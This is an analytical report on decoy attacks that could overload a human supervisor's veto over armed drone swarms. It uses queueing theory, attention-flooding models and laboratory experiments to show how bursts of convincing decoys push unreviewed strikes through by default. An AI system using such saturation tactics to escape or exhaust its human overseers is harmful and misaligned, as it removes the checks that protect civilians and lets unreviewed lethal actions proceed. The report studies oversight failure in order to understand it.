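# Decoy attacks on human veto control of drone swarms

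## What a veto over a drone swarm is and how decoys could overload it

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate their movements and divide tasks among themselves during a mission. The trade magazine European Security & Defence describes the human controller as mainly a supervisor, who steps in only when necessary or when the swarm prompts them to. If the swarm carries weapons, this power to step in can be a veto. The software alerts the supervisor before it attacks a particular target, then goes ahead unless the supervisor stops it in time.

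This lets one person oversee many weapons, provided that the person has time to check the attacks the swarm announces. An enemy may be able to make the swarm announce attacks faster than anyone can check them by setting out many decoys, which are objects or signals that imitate real targets. The veto button would still work, but most attacks might go ahead without any human judgment. Engineers, soldiers and lawyers have so far examined only parts of the question of whether this could happen and whether the swarm would then be fully autonomous in practice.

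### From detection to attack

Twenty small attack drones might be searching a stretch of road for armoured vehicles, with one supervisor some kilometres away. The first step is detection, in which a camera on one of the drones picks up a shape that stands out from the background. The next is classification, in which a program called a classifier compares the shape with the kinds of object it has learned to recognise and gives it a label, such as "tank", and a score for how good the match is. If the label is on the list of permitted targets and the score clears a threshold, the swarm assigns a drone to the attack and sends the supervisor an engagement announcement, which might contain a picture, a position, the label and a countdown.

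The veto window is the time in which the supervisor can still stop the attack, and the countdown shows how much of it is left. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes a simulation of four armed drones in which a countdown box appeared up to 30 seconds before each arming or firing action. The action went ahead unless the operator cancelled it. Within such a window, the supervisor has to notice the countdown, study the picture, perhaps compare it with a map or an intelligence report, and decide whether to stop the attack.

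When the window closes without a decision, the software applies its default, which can be to attack, hold (keep the drone waiting nearby) or abort (drop the target). If the default is to attack, the drone soon passes the point where a veto could have any effect.

A supervisor's silence does not reliably indicate approval. The supervisor may have studied the picture and agreed with the attack, may still be busy with three earlier announcements, or may never have received this one because of jamming. The software cannot distinguish these cases because it receives no input in any of them.

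### Consent and exception

Engineers call this arrangement management by exception. Under management by consent, the machine acts only after a human approves. Mitchell and colleagues reproduce a ten-level scale of automation from earlier work that includes both. Management by consent is level 5, where the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the human approves. Management by exception is level 6, where the computer allows the human a restricted time to veto before it acts. Legal writers tend to speak instead of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a definition of on-the-loop weapons as robots that select targets and deliver force while a human operator oversees them and can override them.

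Some of the swarms that companies describe in public work by consent. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, write that in Ukrainian practice the operator confirms the target and makes the final decision on whether to engage. They develop swarm software used there, so they have an interest in how it looks. One approval can authorize several strikes. According to InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a Bloomberg report, an operator in a demonstration by the American company Auterion marked five spots on the video image of an old British tank and pressed a single button. Five drones then flew the last 200 metres by themselves and struck the tank with chalk charges.

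At the other extreme, humans have no veto. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years earlier. AI identified the targets and no human intervened. Decoys could have wasted those drones, but they could not have overloaded a human supervisor because there wasn't one.

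Management by exception is attractive because it requires less of the human operator. Michael Carey, in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), argues that human approval of each attack needs a communications link, time to decide and "an operator with attention to spare", and that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. A veto needs the same three things. When one is missing, for example because the operator is distracted, a drone that needs consent does not attack, but a drone managed by exception does.

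Consent can also weaken under pressure, because an operator with a long queue of requests may start approving them at a glance. Carey calls this "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". Still, a human has to approve each attack. A swarm that announces its attacks but holds or aborts if nobody responds is therefore under consent, whatever its makers call it. Commanders may dislike that default because a slow supervisor would make the swarm miss real targets.

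### Where decoys enter the chain

US military doctrine, quoted by the European army cooperation body Finabel (2025), defines a decoy as an imitation "intended to deceive enemy surveillance devices or mislead enemy evaluation". A decoy used against a supervised swarm has to do both, starting with the surveillance devices.

If the classifier rejects the decoy, the swarm announces nothing and the supervisor loses no time. The attack therefore works only if decoys get past the classifier, which may be hard to sustain. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, notes that a new imitation may work on first exposure, but a system trained on confirmed examples will label known fakes. Maurin, who served in a command post at Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, and founded a company that makes decoys, concedes this despite having reason to stress how well decoys work. To keep overloading the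 supervisor, an enemy would need imitations that the classifier has not yet learned, or ones so close to the real thing that training helps little. Close imitation involves signals as well as shape. The U.S. Army's *Like Moths to a False Flame*, an article on deception operations, pairs false positions and physical decoys with transmissions that mimic those of actual targets.

Once a decoy gets past the classifier, it only has to take up the supervisor's time, even if the supervisor then dismisses it. An inflatable tank might take twelve seconds to recognise, or only one or two if it has a visible seam down the middle. Flooding works by presenting many plausible objects close enough together in time that their veto windows overlap. A decoy good enough to fool an attentive supervisor would draw a strike without a flood, however much time the supervisor had.

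The number of announcements also depends on the swarm's design. If three drones detect the same inflatable tank from different sides and the software fails to merge their reports, one decoy produces three announcements. A low confidence threshold would also add announcements, because it lets more doubtful objects through to the human.

### What an enemy could gain

Armies are already interested in using decoys in large numbers. Trevithick (2026) reports in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* that deception is becoming a primary task for uncrewed vehicles in the US Army's new concept of operations. According to ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won*, analysts at the research organisation RAND have proposed "fog of war machines", software that would direct swarms of autonomous decoys to hide real forces. This work suggests that a supervisor could one day face false targets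 that move and react, though none of it is specifically about veto windows.

The most obvious benefit of decoys is that they waste the other side's munitions. In a swarm of single-use attack drones, every strike on a decoy uses up a drone. Maurin proposes judging deception by whether the other side spends more on engaging a decoy than the deceiver spent on it, and by whether the deceiver gains freedom of action. Russia has applied the first test in the air, using cheap decoy drones to draw Ukrainian fire away from armed ones.

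A false target can also make the other side reveal itself. In January 2025 the command post did not know who held a trench near Pokrovsk, so Maurin made a fake radio call for help, pretending to be in it. Two minutes later a drone's thermal camera recorded two soldiers coming out of a bunker to check. Their response showed that Russian forces were listening and held the trench. This was one person deceiving others on a very small scale, but a swarm that attacked a decoy might similarly give away its position, its numbers or the kinds of object it looks for.

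Decoys can protect real targets by surrounding them with false ones. Twenty drones cannot strike sixty objects, so the swarm may run out of drones before it hits every real vehicle. A tired supervisor may also veto strikes on real vehicles along with those on decoys.

The worst outcome would be a strike on the wrong people. A classifier can mistake an ambulance or a friendly vehicle for a target even when the enemy does nothing to deceive it, and catching such mistakes is much of the reason for having a veto. A flood of decoys could keep the supervisor too busy to catch one. Mitchell and colleagues warned in 2005 that an overloaded human could fail to call off a weapon aimed at something inappropriate, such as a commercial aircraft.

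### What happens to an overloaded supervisor

A supervisor's review capacity is the number of announcements they can properly examine per minute. When announcements keep arriving faster than that, the supervisor is saturated, and one of three things can happen.

Attacks may proceed unreviewed, because while the supervisor examines some announcements with care, the windows on the others run out and the swarm attacks by default. Or the supervisor may veto everything, perhaps with a single command that halts the swarm. Nobody then dies by mistake, but the enemy has neutralised the swarm with some decoys. Or the supervisor may try to keep up by reviewing hastily, and wrongly allow some attacks and wrongly veto others.

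Real supervisors may mix these responses. When the four-drone simulation overwhelmed its operators, some ignored one or more drones and managed the rest, while others tried to manage all four and missed most of their deadlines. If those deadlines had been for vetoing an attack instead of for firing, each missed deadline would have let an attack go ahead.

Two measures help to distinguish the outcomes. Coverage is the share of announced attacks that a human examines before the veto window closes. Discrimination is how well the supervisor's decisions separate valid targets from decoys and from protected people or objects. Discrimination is a concept from signal detection theory, the study of how well observers tell a signal from noise. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies that theory to people who monitor AI systems, and lists too little presentation time among the things that stop them noticing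 relevant cues. A simple index of discrimination is the share of false targets vetoed minus the share of valid targets vetoed. A perfect supervisor scores 100 percentage points, and one who guesses scores about zero.

High coverage does not guarantee good discrimination. In an invented example, a swarm announces 60 attacks, 20 on real vehicles and 40 on decoys, and each attack goes ahead unless the supervisor vetoes it. Supervisor A glances at all 60 announcements. Supervisor B examines only 15, 5 for real vehicles and 10 for decoys, but judges all 15 correctly.

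| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Announcements examined | 60 of 60 | 15 of 60 |
| Coverage | 100% | 25% |
| Real targets vetoed | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Decoys vetoed | 10 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Decoys attacked | 30 | 30 |

Supervisor A has perfect coverage but no discrimination. A vetoes a quarter of the real targets and a quarter of the decoys, so one in three of the 45 attacks that go ahead is on a real target, the same proportion as in the original 60. Random vetoes would have done as well. Supervisor B discriminates perfectly among the announcements examined, but 45 attacks go ahead that no human has looked at. Both supervisors let the swarm attack 30 decoys, but an official who checked only whether a human had opened each announcement would prefer A.

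De facto full autonomy is a state in which a veto exists on paper, but silence means attack and coverage or discrimination is near zero. This can happen when too many attacks go unreviewed, or when review is so hasty that it no longer discriminates, as with Supervisor A. Hasty review that still catches most of the mistakes is degraded human control. Vetoing every attack also scores zero on discrimination, but it is not de facto full autonomy because no attacks go ahead. There is no agreed threshold for "near zero", and Supervisor B, at 25 percent, is partway there.

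The definition covers more than the veto button because a button is only part of control. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites causal power, epistemic access (knowing enough about what the system is doing), self-control and fitting intentions as the four requirements for effective oversight. A saturated supervisor still has causal power over any single attack but has lost epistemic access to most of them. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) presents the same difficulty through an imagined weapon whose supervisor has "a very restricted time in which to veto engagement", and raises the question of under what conditions she can actually use that veto.

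### A hypothesis assembled from separate findings

For decoys to turn a veto into de facto full autonomy, four conditions must hold at once. The classifier must keep mistaking the decoys for targets. The decoys must trigger announcements faster than the supervisor can review them, despite any filtering or grouping by the software. The swarm must attack by default when the supervisor does not respond. And the supervisor must fail to halt the whole swarm on realising what is happening. There is evidence on several of these conditions separately, but no publicly known experiment has combined a swarm, a veto window and an enemy's decoys.

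Maurin expects a decoy to create a false picture or, even if analysts or a classifier reject it, to use up the analysts' attention or the classifier's processing capacity first. He calls both effects undemonstrated hypotheses. He saw a human reaction to a fake call near Pokrovsk, but he describes the effect on automated classifiers as "my proposal, not an observed result".

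## Mathematical models of an overloaded supervisor

Maurin's hypothesis that decoys can use up attention is partly arithmetic. A supervisor who needs ten seconds for each picture cannot examine twelve a minute. Mathematical models use this limit to estimate how many attacks would go ahead unexamined for a given number of decoys. They cannot show how people behave in front of a real screen, because the modellers assume that behaviour.

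### A queue whose jobs expire

Queueing theory is the mathematics of waiting lines. In its basic model, customers arrive, wait their turn and take up a server's time. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes US Navy research that applies the theory to a simulated mission in which one operator protects an oil platform with air, surface and underwater vehicles. The customers are tasks, such as identifying a contact from a picture or ordering an attack on it. The servers are the operator, the planning software and the vehicles. The operator has to order every attack, so a task that waits too long delays the attack.

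Air defence offers a closer parallel to a veto. *Multi-ship cooperative air defense model based on queuing theory* (Ma, Wu and Liu, 2022) treats incoming missiles as customers and ships as servers. A missile gets through if its wait for interception lasts longer than its flight across the ship's range. The same model describes veto control if announcements replace the missiles, the supervisor replaces the ship and the veto window replaces the flight time.

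Four quantities describe this queue. The arrival rate, λ, is the number of announcements per minute. The review capacity, μ, is the number of announcements the supervisor can review per minute, so a supervisor who averages ten seconds per review has a capacity of six. The deadline, D, is the length of the veto window. Utilisation, ρ, is the arrival rate divided by the capacity. When ρ is below 1 and no announcements expire, it equals the share of time the supervisor is busy. When ρ is 2, announcements arrive twice as fast as the supervisor can review them.

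In some queueing models, customers give up only while they are waiting. *Construction of a stationary FIFO queue with impatient customers* (2008) also covers the case where a customer leaves if waiting and service together take longer than the deadline. That case fits a veto, because a decision made after the attack is useless even if the supervisor began studying the picture before it. It also accounts for wasted effort, since a supervisor who opens an announcement with four seconds left, but needs ten, uses up those four seconds and still can't decide in time.

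Expiry also hides the overload. In an ordinary queue, too much work produces a backlog that grows until somebody notices. Queues whose customers give up remain stable under any load, as *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems* (2017) notes, so overload shows up as lost jobs instead. If 12 announcements arrive each minute and each stays on the screen for at most 30 seconds, the screen shows no more than six at a time on average, even if the supervisor reviews none of them. A commander watching the screen might think the supervisor was keeping up.

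### The ceiling on coverage

Over T minutes, λT announcements arrive, and the supervisor can finish at most μT reviews. Dividing the reviews by the announcements gives a ceiling:

coverage ≤ μ / λ = 1 / ρ

If ρ is 1 or less, the ceiling is 100 percent. The ceiling applies to any order of review, if the supervisor handles one announcement at a time and does not cut reviews short. It does not depend on the length of the veto window. A longer window helps at the start of a flood, but if the flood continues, more announcements pile up in the extra time and the supervisor falls behind again.

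*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) reaches the same limit for patent offices, courts and scientific journals that receive large numbers of AI-written submissions. Reviewers can properly review every submission only if the volume of submissions multiplied by the time each one needs stays within their capacity. Naito calls this an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions, but the arithmetic applies in any setting. Beyond the limit, reviewers, like an overloaded supervisor, must either leave some items unreviewed or review each one less thoroughly.

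Naito's argument also assumes that anyone can submit, so the number of submissions can exceed what reviewers can check. An enemy can similarly use decoys to trigger more announcements than a supervisor can check, though decoys cost money. A second supervisor doubles the capacity if the two can divide the announcements without duplicating work, but the enemy can cancel the gain by making the swarm announce twice as many attacks.

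### Missed reviews below the ceiling

Actual coverage can fall well short of the ceiling because announcements do not arrive evenly. Suppose three arrive per minute on average, half of what the supervisor can handle, and each has a 30-second window. If four drones come over a ridge together and each announces a target, the supervisor finishes three reviews after 10, 20 and 30 seconds, and the fourth window closes before its review begins. The supervisor may then have nothing to do for a minute, but it is too late to review the fourth target before the attack.

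Ma and colleagues derive the chance that a job waits longer than x when arrivals and service times vary at random and there is one server:

P(wait > x) = ρe^(−μ(1−ρ)x)

If reviews average ten seconds and the supervisor is busy half the time, 18 percent of announcements wait more than 20 seconds, which leaves less than ten seconds of a 30-second window for review. If the supervisor is busy 80 percent of the time, 54 percent wait that long, even though the supervisor could in principle still review every announcement.

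These figures are pessimistic, because the formula assumes that the server works through every job in order, even those already too late. *Heavy traffic analysis for EDF queues with reneging* (Kruk, Lehoczky and colleagues, 2011) compares that policy with one that drops jobs when their deadlines pass, and gives approximate formulas for a server that is close to fully loaded. If reviews take exactly ten seconds, the veto window is a minute and random arrivals bring utilisation to 95 percent, a supervisor who finishes every review would be late on about 57 percent of the work. A supervisor who drops expired announcements would lose only about 7 percent of the work. The share of announcements lost would be about twice that, because the supervisor would have spent time on some of them before they expired.

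The same authors prove that taking the job with the nearest deadline first minimises the work lost. When all veto windows are equally long, this means taking announcements in the order they arrive. But the rule counts all review time as equally valuable, so it gives no priority to an announcement that might concern an ambulance.

Near full load, losses grow with the variation in arrival and review times. If announcements came exactly ten seconds apart and each review took exactly ten seconds, a supervisor could keep up indefinitely. An enemy can cause greater losses than random variation does by revealing many decoys at once, because the supervisor can then finish only as many reviews as fit into one veto window. With a 30-second window and ten-second reviews, the supervisor could review three announcements in a burst of 12, or 25 percent. The length of the window therefore strongly affects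 coverage in a short burst, although it does not affect the long-run ceiling.

### Two real targets and ten decoys

In an invented example, a swarm finds two real targets and ten convincing decoys every minute. It announces an attack on each and carries it out if nobody responds. The supervisor judges every reviewed target correctly but needs ten seconds per review, and so can review only six targets a minute.

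The supervisor can examine at most half of the 12 announcements. If the reviews fall at random, they cover one real target and five decoys a minute. The supervisor allows the attack on the real target and vetoes the other five. The swarm attacks the remaining real target and five decoys by default. It therefore carries out seven attacks a minute, only one of which a human has reviewed.

A swarm of twenty single-use drones would be used up in just under three minutes, after hitting about six real targets instead of the twenty it could have hit without the decoys. If the classifier also misclassified an ambulance as a target during one of those minutes, there would be 13 announcements that minute, and the chance that the supervisor examined the one for the ambulance would be 6 in 13, or 46 percent.

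Even so, this is not de facto full autonomy. Coverage is 50 percent. Discrimination is also 50 percent, because the supervisor vetoes half of the decoys and none of the real targets. The table shows how many decoys would reduce coverage further, with everything else unchanged.

| Decoys per minute | Highest possible coverage | Real targets unexamined per minute | Decoys unexamined per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
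| 4 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 50% | 1 | 5 |
| 22 | 25% | 1.5 | 16.5 |
| 58 | 10% | 1.8 | 52.2 |

Each halving of coverage requires twice as many announcements. To reduce coverage to 10 percent, the enemy would have to put almost one new decoy a second in front of the swarm, and the swarm would have to keep announcing attacks on them. A small swarm would run out of drones almost at once. Bringing coverage close to zero therefore takes more decoys with a sustained flood than with a sudden burst. The supervisor can also lose control by reviewing attacks hastily or while distracted, which a simple queue model leaves out.

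### Feints aimed at human attention

Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks*, model how distraction affects a human operator. An informational denial-of-service attack overloads a person with alerts, much as an ordinary denial-of-service attack overloads a computer with requests. The attacker mixes real attacks with feints, which are false attacks meant to trigger alerts, and the alerts do not show which attacks are real. The operator inspects the alerts and judges each attack to be real, a feint or of unknown type. Their example is a nuclear power plant control room, where warnings pop up all over the screen.

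In the basic version of the model, the operator switches to each new alert as soon as it appears, so the time for inspecting an alert is the gap until the next one. Accuracy is a step function of that time. In the case study, the function has a single step, so an inspection shorter than the threshold never produces a correct decision, and a longer one does so with a fixed probability.

If alerts arrive at random at rate λ and an inspection needs τ seconds, the chance that the gap between alerts is longer than τ is e^(−λτ). The probability of a correct decision is this chance times the operator's accuracy when the gap is that long. Huang and Zhu define the severity of the attack as one minus this probability, so severity rises with λτ. Doubling the alert rate therefore increases severity as much as doubling the inspection time.

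The 12 announcements a minute in the earlier example is a rate of 0.2 a second. With a threshold of ten seconds, λτ is 2, the same as the utilisation in the queue. If accuracy is perfect beyond the threshold, the operator decides correctly on e^(−2), or 13.5 percent, of the alerts. A supervisor who finished each review before starting another could manage up to 50 percent. The distracted operator does worse because he or she spends time on inspections that the next alert interrupts.

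### Ignoring some alerts on purpose

Huang and Zhu propose to reduce the interruptions by highlighting only every m-th alert and making the others inconspicuous. The operator can then study a highlighted alert until the next highlighted one arrives. The inspection reaches the threshold if fewer than m new alerts arrive in the meantime. With random arrivals and perfect accuracy beyond the threshold, the probability of this is:

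q(m) = e^(−λτ) × [1 + λτ + (λτ)²/2! + … + (λτ)^(m−1)/(m−1)!]

The supervisor inspects only one alert in m, so the share of all alerts decided correctly is q(m)/m. The results for λτ = 2 follow.

| Highlighted alerts | Chance of a correct decision on a highlighted alert | Correct decisions as a share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Every alert (m = 1) | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Every 2nd | 40.6% | 20.3% |
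| Every 3rd | 67.7% | 22.6% |
| Every 4th | 85.7% | 21.4% |

Hiding two alerts out of three raises the number of correct decisions from about 1.6 to 2.7 a minute. Hiding more makes interruptions less likely during each inspection but wastes time, because the operator often keeps looking at an alert after reaching a decision. No choice of m can restore full coverage, because the operator never inspects hidden alerts. Each correct decision also takes at least ten seconds, so the share of alerts decided correctly can never exceed 50 percent.

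Huang and Zhu's severity measure can leave out this loss, because once some alerts are hidden it covers only the highlighted ones. In their case study, it falls to 4 percent as m grows, while the number of uninspected alerts keeps rising. They count uninspected alerts separately, as a penalty. If that penalty is very high compared with the reward for a correct decision, they recommend letting the operator skim as many alerts as possible. If the two are similar, hiding some alerts reduces the total risk, a result they call the "law of rational risk-reduction inattention".

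This result comes partly from totaling the costs over inspections. A longer inspection spans more alerts, so a large m looks worse partly because each inspection covers more of the attack. For a swarm, it makes more sense to count the cost per announcement, since each one can end in an attack. In the example above, every third alert is then the best choice whatever the cost of an unexamined announcement, because it gives the most correct decisions.

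A more serious weakness is the step in the accuracy curve. It makes nine seconds of inspection worthless and ten seconds sufficient, so the model favours anything that prevents interruptions. People may instead learn most from the first few seconds and less from each later one. Suppose the chance of a correct decision after t seconds is 1 − e^(−t/10), which gives 63 percent after ten seconds. Highlighting every alert then yields correct decisions on 33 percent of alerts, compared with 28 percent for highlighting every second alert and 23 percent for every third, so deliberate inattention now makes things worse. The same holds for any curve that starts at zero and flattens over time, because two short looks are then at least as useful as one look of the same total length. Whether to hide announcements from a supervisor therefore depends on how quickly people can recognise a decoy, which only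 experiments can show.

### RADAMS and the product principle

A follow-up paper, *RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021), gives the operator more human features and lets software learn which alerts to play down. The name stands for "resilient and adaptive alert and attention management strategy". The operator has levels of expertise and stress, and stress rises with the number of alerts that arrive during an inspection. Stress affects efficiency through the Yerkes–Dodson law, a finding in psychology that performance is best at moderate arousal and falls when pressure becomes too great.

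An overloaded operator might spend twenty seconds on an alert but accomplish only ten seconds' worth of inspection. If the alert requires more inspection than that, the response remains incomplete. Even with enough time, the operator lacks the skill to identify some attacks. The operator can also switch to an alert that looks more urgent, and the software reminds the operator to move on once an alert is too old for a response to help.

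Huang and Zhu then analyse a simpler case, in which alerts arrive at random and the operator tries to inspect all of them. They prove that both the probability of an incomplete response and the overall risk increase with the product of the arrival rate and the inspection time, a result they call the "Product Principle of Attention". An enemy can therefore use fewer decoys if each takes longer to inspect. Ten inflatable tanks that take twelve seconds each to recognise create as much work as sixty that take two seconds each, provided that the classifier accepts both kinds.

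In this model too, hiding too many alerts increases the risk. Hiding alerts can reduce the rate of incomplete responses only as far as the operator's skill allows, while each hidden alert adds a fixed amount of risk.

The simulation models an industrial control system in which alerts arrive every 6 to 15 seconds on average. Inspecting a real attack takes 15 or 20 seconds on average. An incomplete response costs $300, and a correct one earns a reward. The software can play down up to the next three alerts, and it learns by trial and error which choice keeps the total cost lowest. Compared with leaving all alerts visible, the learned strategy cuts the risk by 16 to 20 percent, depending on the type of alert. The largest reduction is from $1,527 to $1,221.

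That is a modest gain, and it comes from simulated operators whose behaviour follows equations that Huang and Zhu chose. The software also has to learn from alerts. Huang and Zhu assume more than 10,000 in a 24-hour shift, whereas a swarm attack may last a few minutes and produce a few dozen announcements. The software would therefore have to be trained beforehand in exercises, and an enemy's decoys might look and arrive quite differently from those used in training.

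### What flooding costs the attacker

More frequent feints increase the risk to the defender but cost the attacker money, a tradeoff Huang and Zhu call the attacker's dilemma. In their simulation, a real attack costs four cents and a feint costs less, and in one experiment the attacker has $270 for a 24-hour shift. If feints cost a tenth as much as real attacks, the attacker does best by using as many as possible. Once feints exceed 80 percent of the total, the learned strategy no longer reduces the risk. If feints cost half as much as real attacks, the best mixture is about equal parts of each. For the same money, replacing real attacks with feints produces up to ten times as many alerts in the first case and at most twice as many in the second.

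These prices have little to do with the price of an inflatable tank, and the incentives also differ. A hacker wants the operator to overlook a real attack, but an army that sets out decoys does not want the supervisor to overlook its real vehicles, because the swarm attacks whatever the supervisor fails to examine. The finding about equal parts therefore does not apply to a swarm, although the general conflict between frequency and cost does.

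The table of decoys gives a more direct estimate. With perfectly even arrivals and perfect judgment, the first four decoys a minute only take up the supervisor's time, because the supervisor can still examine every announcement. Each additional decoy draws between two-thirds of a drone and almost a whole drone. An enemy with few decoys may therefore do better to save them for one burst. The gain per decoy then depends on the price of a decoy relative to that of an attack drone, and on whether the decoy survives to attract another drone.

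*STARDIS* (2026), a game-theoretic model of attacks on satellites, lets the attacker choose when to strike. An attack is more likely to succeed when the intrusion detector is heavily loaded, and it carries a larger penalty if the attacker has been active recently. Both features favour short attacks at busy moments over a constant flood. The defender is a machine, so the model provides no evidence about how quickly a person tires or recovers.

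### How well the assumptions fit a swarm

The cyber models assume that an uninspected alert can be dealt with later. RADAMS queues such alerts for delayed inspection, so an analyst may still catch the intruder. A supervisor cannot veto a strike after it has happened. If the swarm attacks by default, each announcement hidden from the supervisor lets a strike go ahead, so a method that reduces risk in a security centre could increase it in a swarm. If the default is to hold or abort, the same method would only make the swarm miss some real targets.

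The simple queue also assumes that the supervisor's speed stays the same under pressure. *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019) describes a model by Savla and Frazzoli in which the time a task takes depends on how busy the operator has recently been. If all tasks are equally large and this relationship has a suitable shape, the best policy is to give an idle operator a new task only once their recent utilisation has fallen to a certain level. This would work for a swarm only if the attacks were also delayed, because a countdown that started while the software held back the announcement would leave the supervisor less time to veto.

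Other modellers let pressure affect whether the operator responds. In *Optimal Remote Estimation Over Use-Dependent Packet-Drop Channels* (2016), the operator of several drones becomes more likely to ignore a request as the average number of recent requests rises. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a tiring reviewer of AI agents' actions and finds that asking for review of every action can be less safe than asking for fewer reviews. If decoys have a similar effect on a supervisor, the simple queue model is too optimistic. If capacity fell from six reviews a minute to four, the ceiling in the main example would drop from 50 to 33 percent. However, these authors assumed the effect of workload, and laboratory experiments are needed to measure its actual size.

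The most recent model, in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026), simulates a small swarm of two aerial drones and a ground vehicle guarding a stretch of coast against an intruding drone. The system needs a supervisor's consent to intercept, and a program that answers after a fixed delay plays the supervisor. The evidence for the threat remained valid for about 18.5 seconds after the first confirmation. With delays of 0, 5 or 10 seconds, approval launched an interception in all 20 runs at each setting. With a delay of 20 seconds, approval always came too late to launch one.

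Under management by exception, a veto after 20 seconds would be too late to stop an attack with an 18.5-second window. The simulation had only one intruder at a time, so it did not test overload. But if two such threats appeared together, a supervisor who needed ten seconds to review each could finish only one review before the windows closed.

Borghoff and colleagues also switched off the simulated sensors and fed the system forged radar, radio and camera observations of a nonexistent target. The software confirmed the false threat in all twenty runs. It launched a mission in all ten runs where the supervisor approved and in none of the ten where the supervisor refused, so the human decision was the only digital barrier against the forgery.

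## Laboratory experiments on heavy workload and frequent false alarms

The simulation by Borghoff and colleagues used a program with a fixed delay as the supervisor, whereas laboratory experiments use people. Some experiments measure how well a person keeps track of several simulated vehicles, and others measure how judgment shifts when most alarms are false or nearly all are correct. The experiment closest to a veto over a swarm took place at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) about twenty years ago, but only three of its participants had a veto.

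### Four drones and a 30-second veto

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) analyses the four-drone simulation with the countdown boxes described earlier. The drones flew themselves along planned routes and had to destroy a set of air defence targets, each within a short time slot. The participant had to change the plan when something unexpected happened, steer the drones around threats and answer typed questions from a simulated superior.

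The participants were ten men and two women with an average age of 26. Nine were officer cadets or serving officers, and nine had some flying experience, but none had operated drones in service. They trained for 90 to 120 minutes and had to pass a practice session. Cummings and Mitchell then gave each group of three a different level of automation.

| Level | What the software did |
|---|---|
| Manual | Listed targets, deadlines and arrival times in a table |
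| Passive | Showed the same information as a coloured timeline |
| Active | Added warnings of busy periods to the timeline and suggested which attacks to delay |
| Super active | Showed the timeline, and armed and fired by itself unless the participant vetoed within 30 seconds |

Only the super active level is management by exception. Every participant completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected events and one with 13. An event might be a new threat area, a new target or a system failure that forced a drone to return to base. In the busier session, two or three events sometimes occurred within a minute of each other.

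Participants had few chances to use a veto. A session had 19 targets, and a drone had to arm and then fire at each one, so a participant at the highest level would have seen about 38 countdowns in 30 minutes. That is little more than one a minute, compared with 12 a minute in the queueing example. The countdowns alone could hardly have overloaded participants. Their other tasks did that, so the experiment tests whether people use a veto well when they are busy with something else.

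### Problems that nobody noticed

In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, drones waited for help an average of 81.5 seconds while the participant worked on the drone's problem, 35.0 seconds in a queue behind another drone, and 263.7 seconds when the participant had not noticed the problem. A typical unnoticed problem was a drone circling over a target because the participant had forgotten to order it to fire.

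These figures appear to be totals for a half-hour session, not the length of a single delay. They add up to 380 seconds. Mitchell and colleagues report that at least one drone was waiting for an average of 346 seconds in total, counting overlapping delays only once. Unnoticed problems took up ten seconds in one participant's session and almost 14 minutes in another's.

None of the three averages measures the time a person needs for a veto. They pool all four levels of automation, so three-quarters of the participants had no veto. They also measure how long a drone went without help, not how long a person took to examine a target. Some of the waiting time came from a scoring rule that added 30 seconds for every missed target.

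Cummings and Mitchell counted a problem as unnoticed only if the participant was not working on anything else. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 percent of all waiting time in the quieter session and 72 percent in the busier one. The queue models leave out this kind of delay, because in them an announcement waits only while the supervisor is busy with another one. A supervisor might likewise let a veto window close while having time to spare, and coverage would then fall below the ceiling set by the arrival rate. The loss might be smaller, though, because a countdown box is easier to notice than a drone flying in circles.

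Sessions with more unnoticed waiting time also had much lower performance scores, with a correlation of −0.89. The two measures partly overlap, because a drone left circling adds to the waiting time and misses its targets.

### Seven wrong strikes in the busier session

Headquarters occasionally cancelled a target, using a red message and an alert sound, and the participant then had to keep the drone from attacking. Each participant nominally received two cancellations in the quieter session and three in the busier one. The 12 participants made one wrong strike in the quieter session and seven in the busier one. If they all received the nominal number of cancellations, the error rate rose from about 4 percent to 19 percent.

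The difference between the sessions was statistically significant, but the difference between levels of automation was not. With so few errors, a large effect of automation could easily have gone undetected.

Mitchell and colleagues report that the three participants with a veto correctly cancelled an arming or firing action 13 times. The participants used the veto box for only five of these cancellations. For the other eight, they deleted the target from the drone's route, although this took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues see this as a sign that the participants understood the situation well. The result is less encouraging for a swarm that finds its own targets. The MIT participants knew the targets in advance and could remove one before or during the countdown, but the supervisor of such a swarm may first learn of a target from the engagement announcement.

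On several other occasions, the participants failed to veto an attack they should have stopped. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, suspect automation bias, a tendency to accept a computer's proposal without looking for evidence against it. They suggest management by exception may be unsuitable for releasing weapons, even though the participants who used it had the best overall scores.

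The evidence for automation bias is thin. The manual group, whose members had to arm and fire every weapon themselves, made the most wrong strikes. Haste or distraction could explain the errors in both the manual and veto groups. Response times to the typed questions, a measure of spare attention, fit that explanation. Participants with the veto took as long to answer as those in the manual group, and longer than those at the two middle levels. Automating arming and firing had not left them more attention for other tasks. Mitchell and colleagues think this was because keeping track of what the software was doing took effort.

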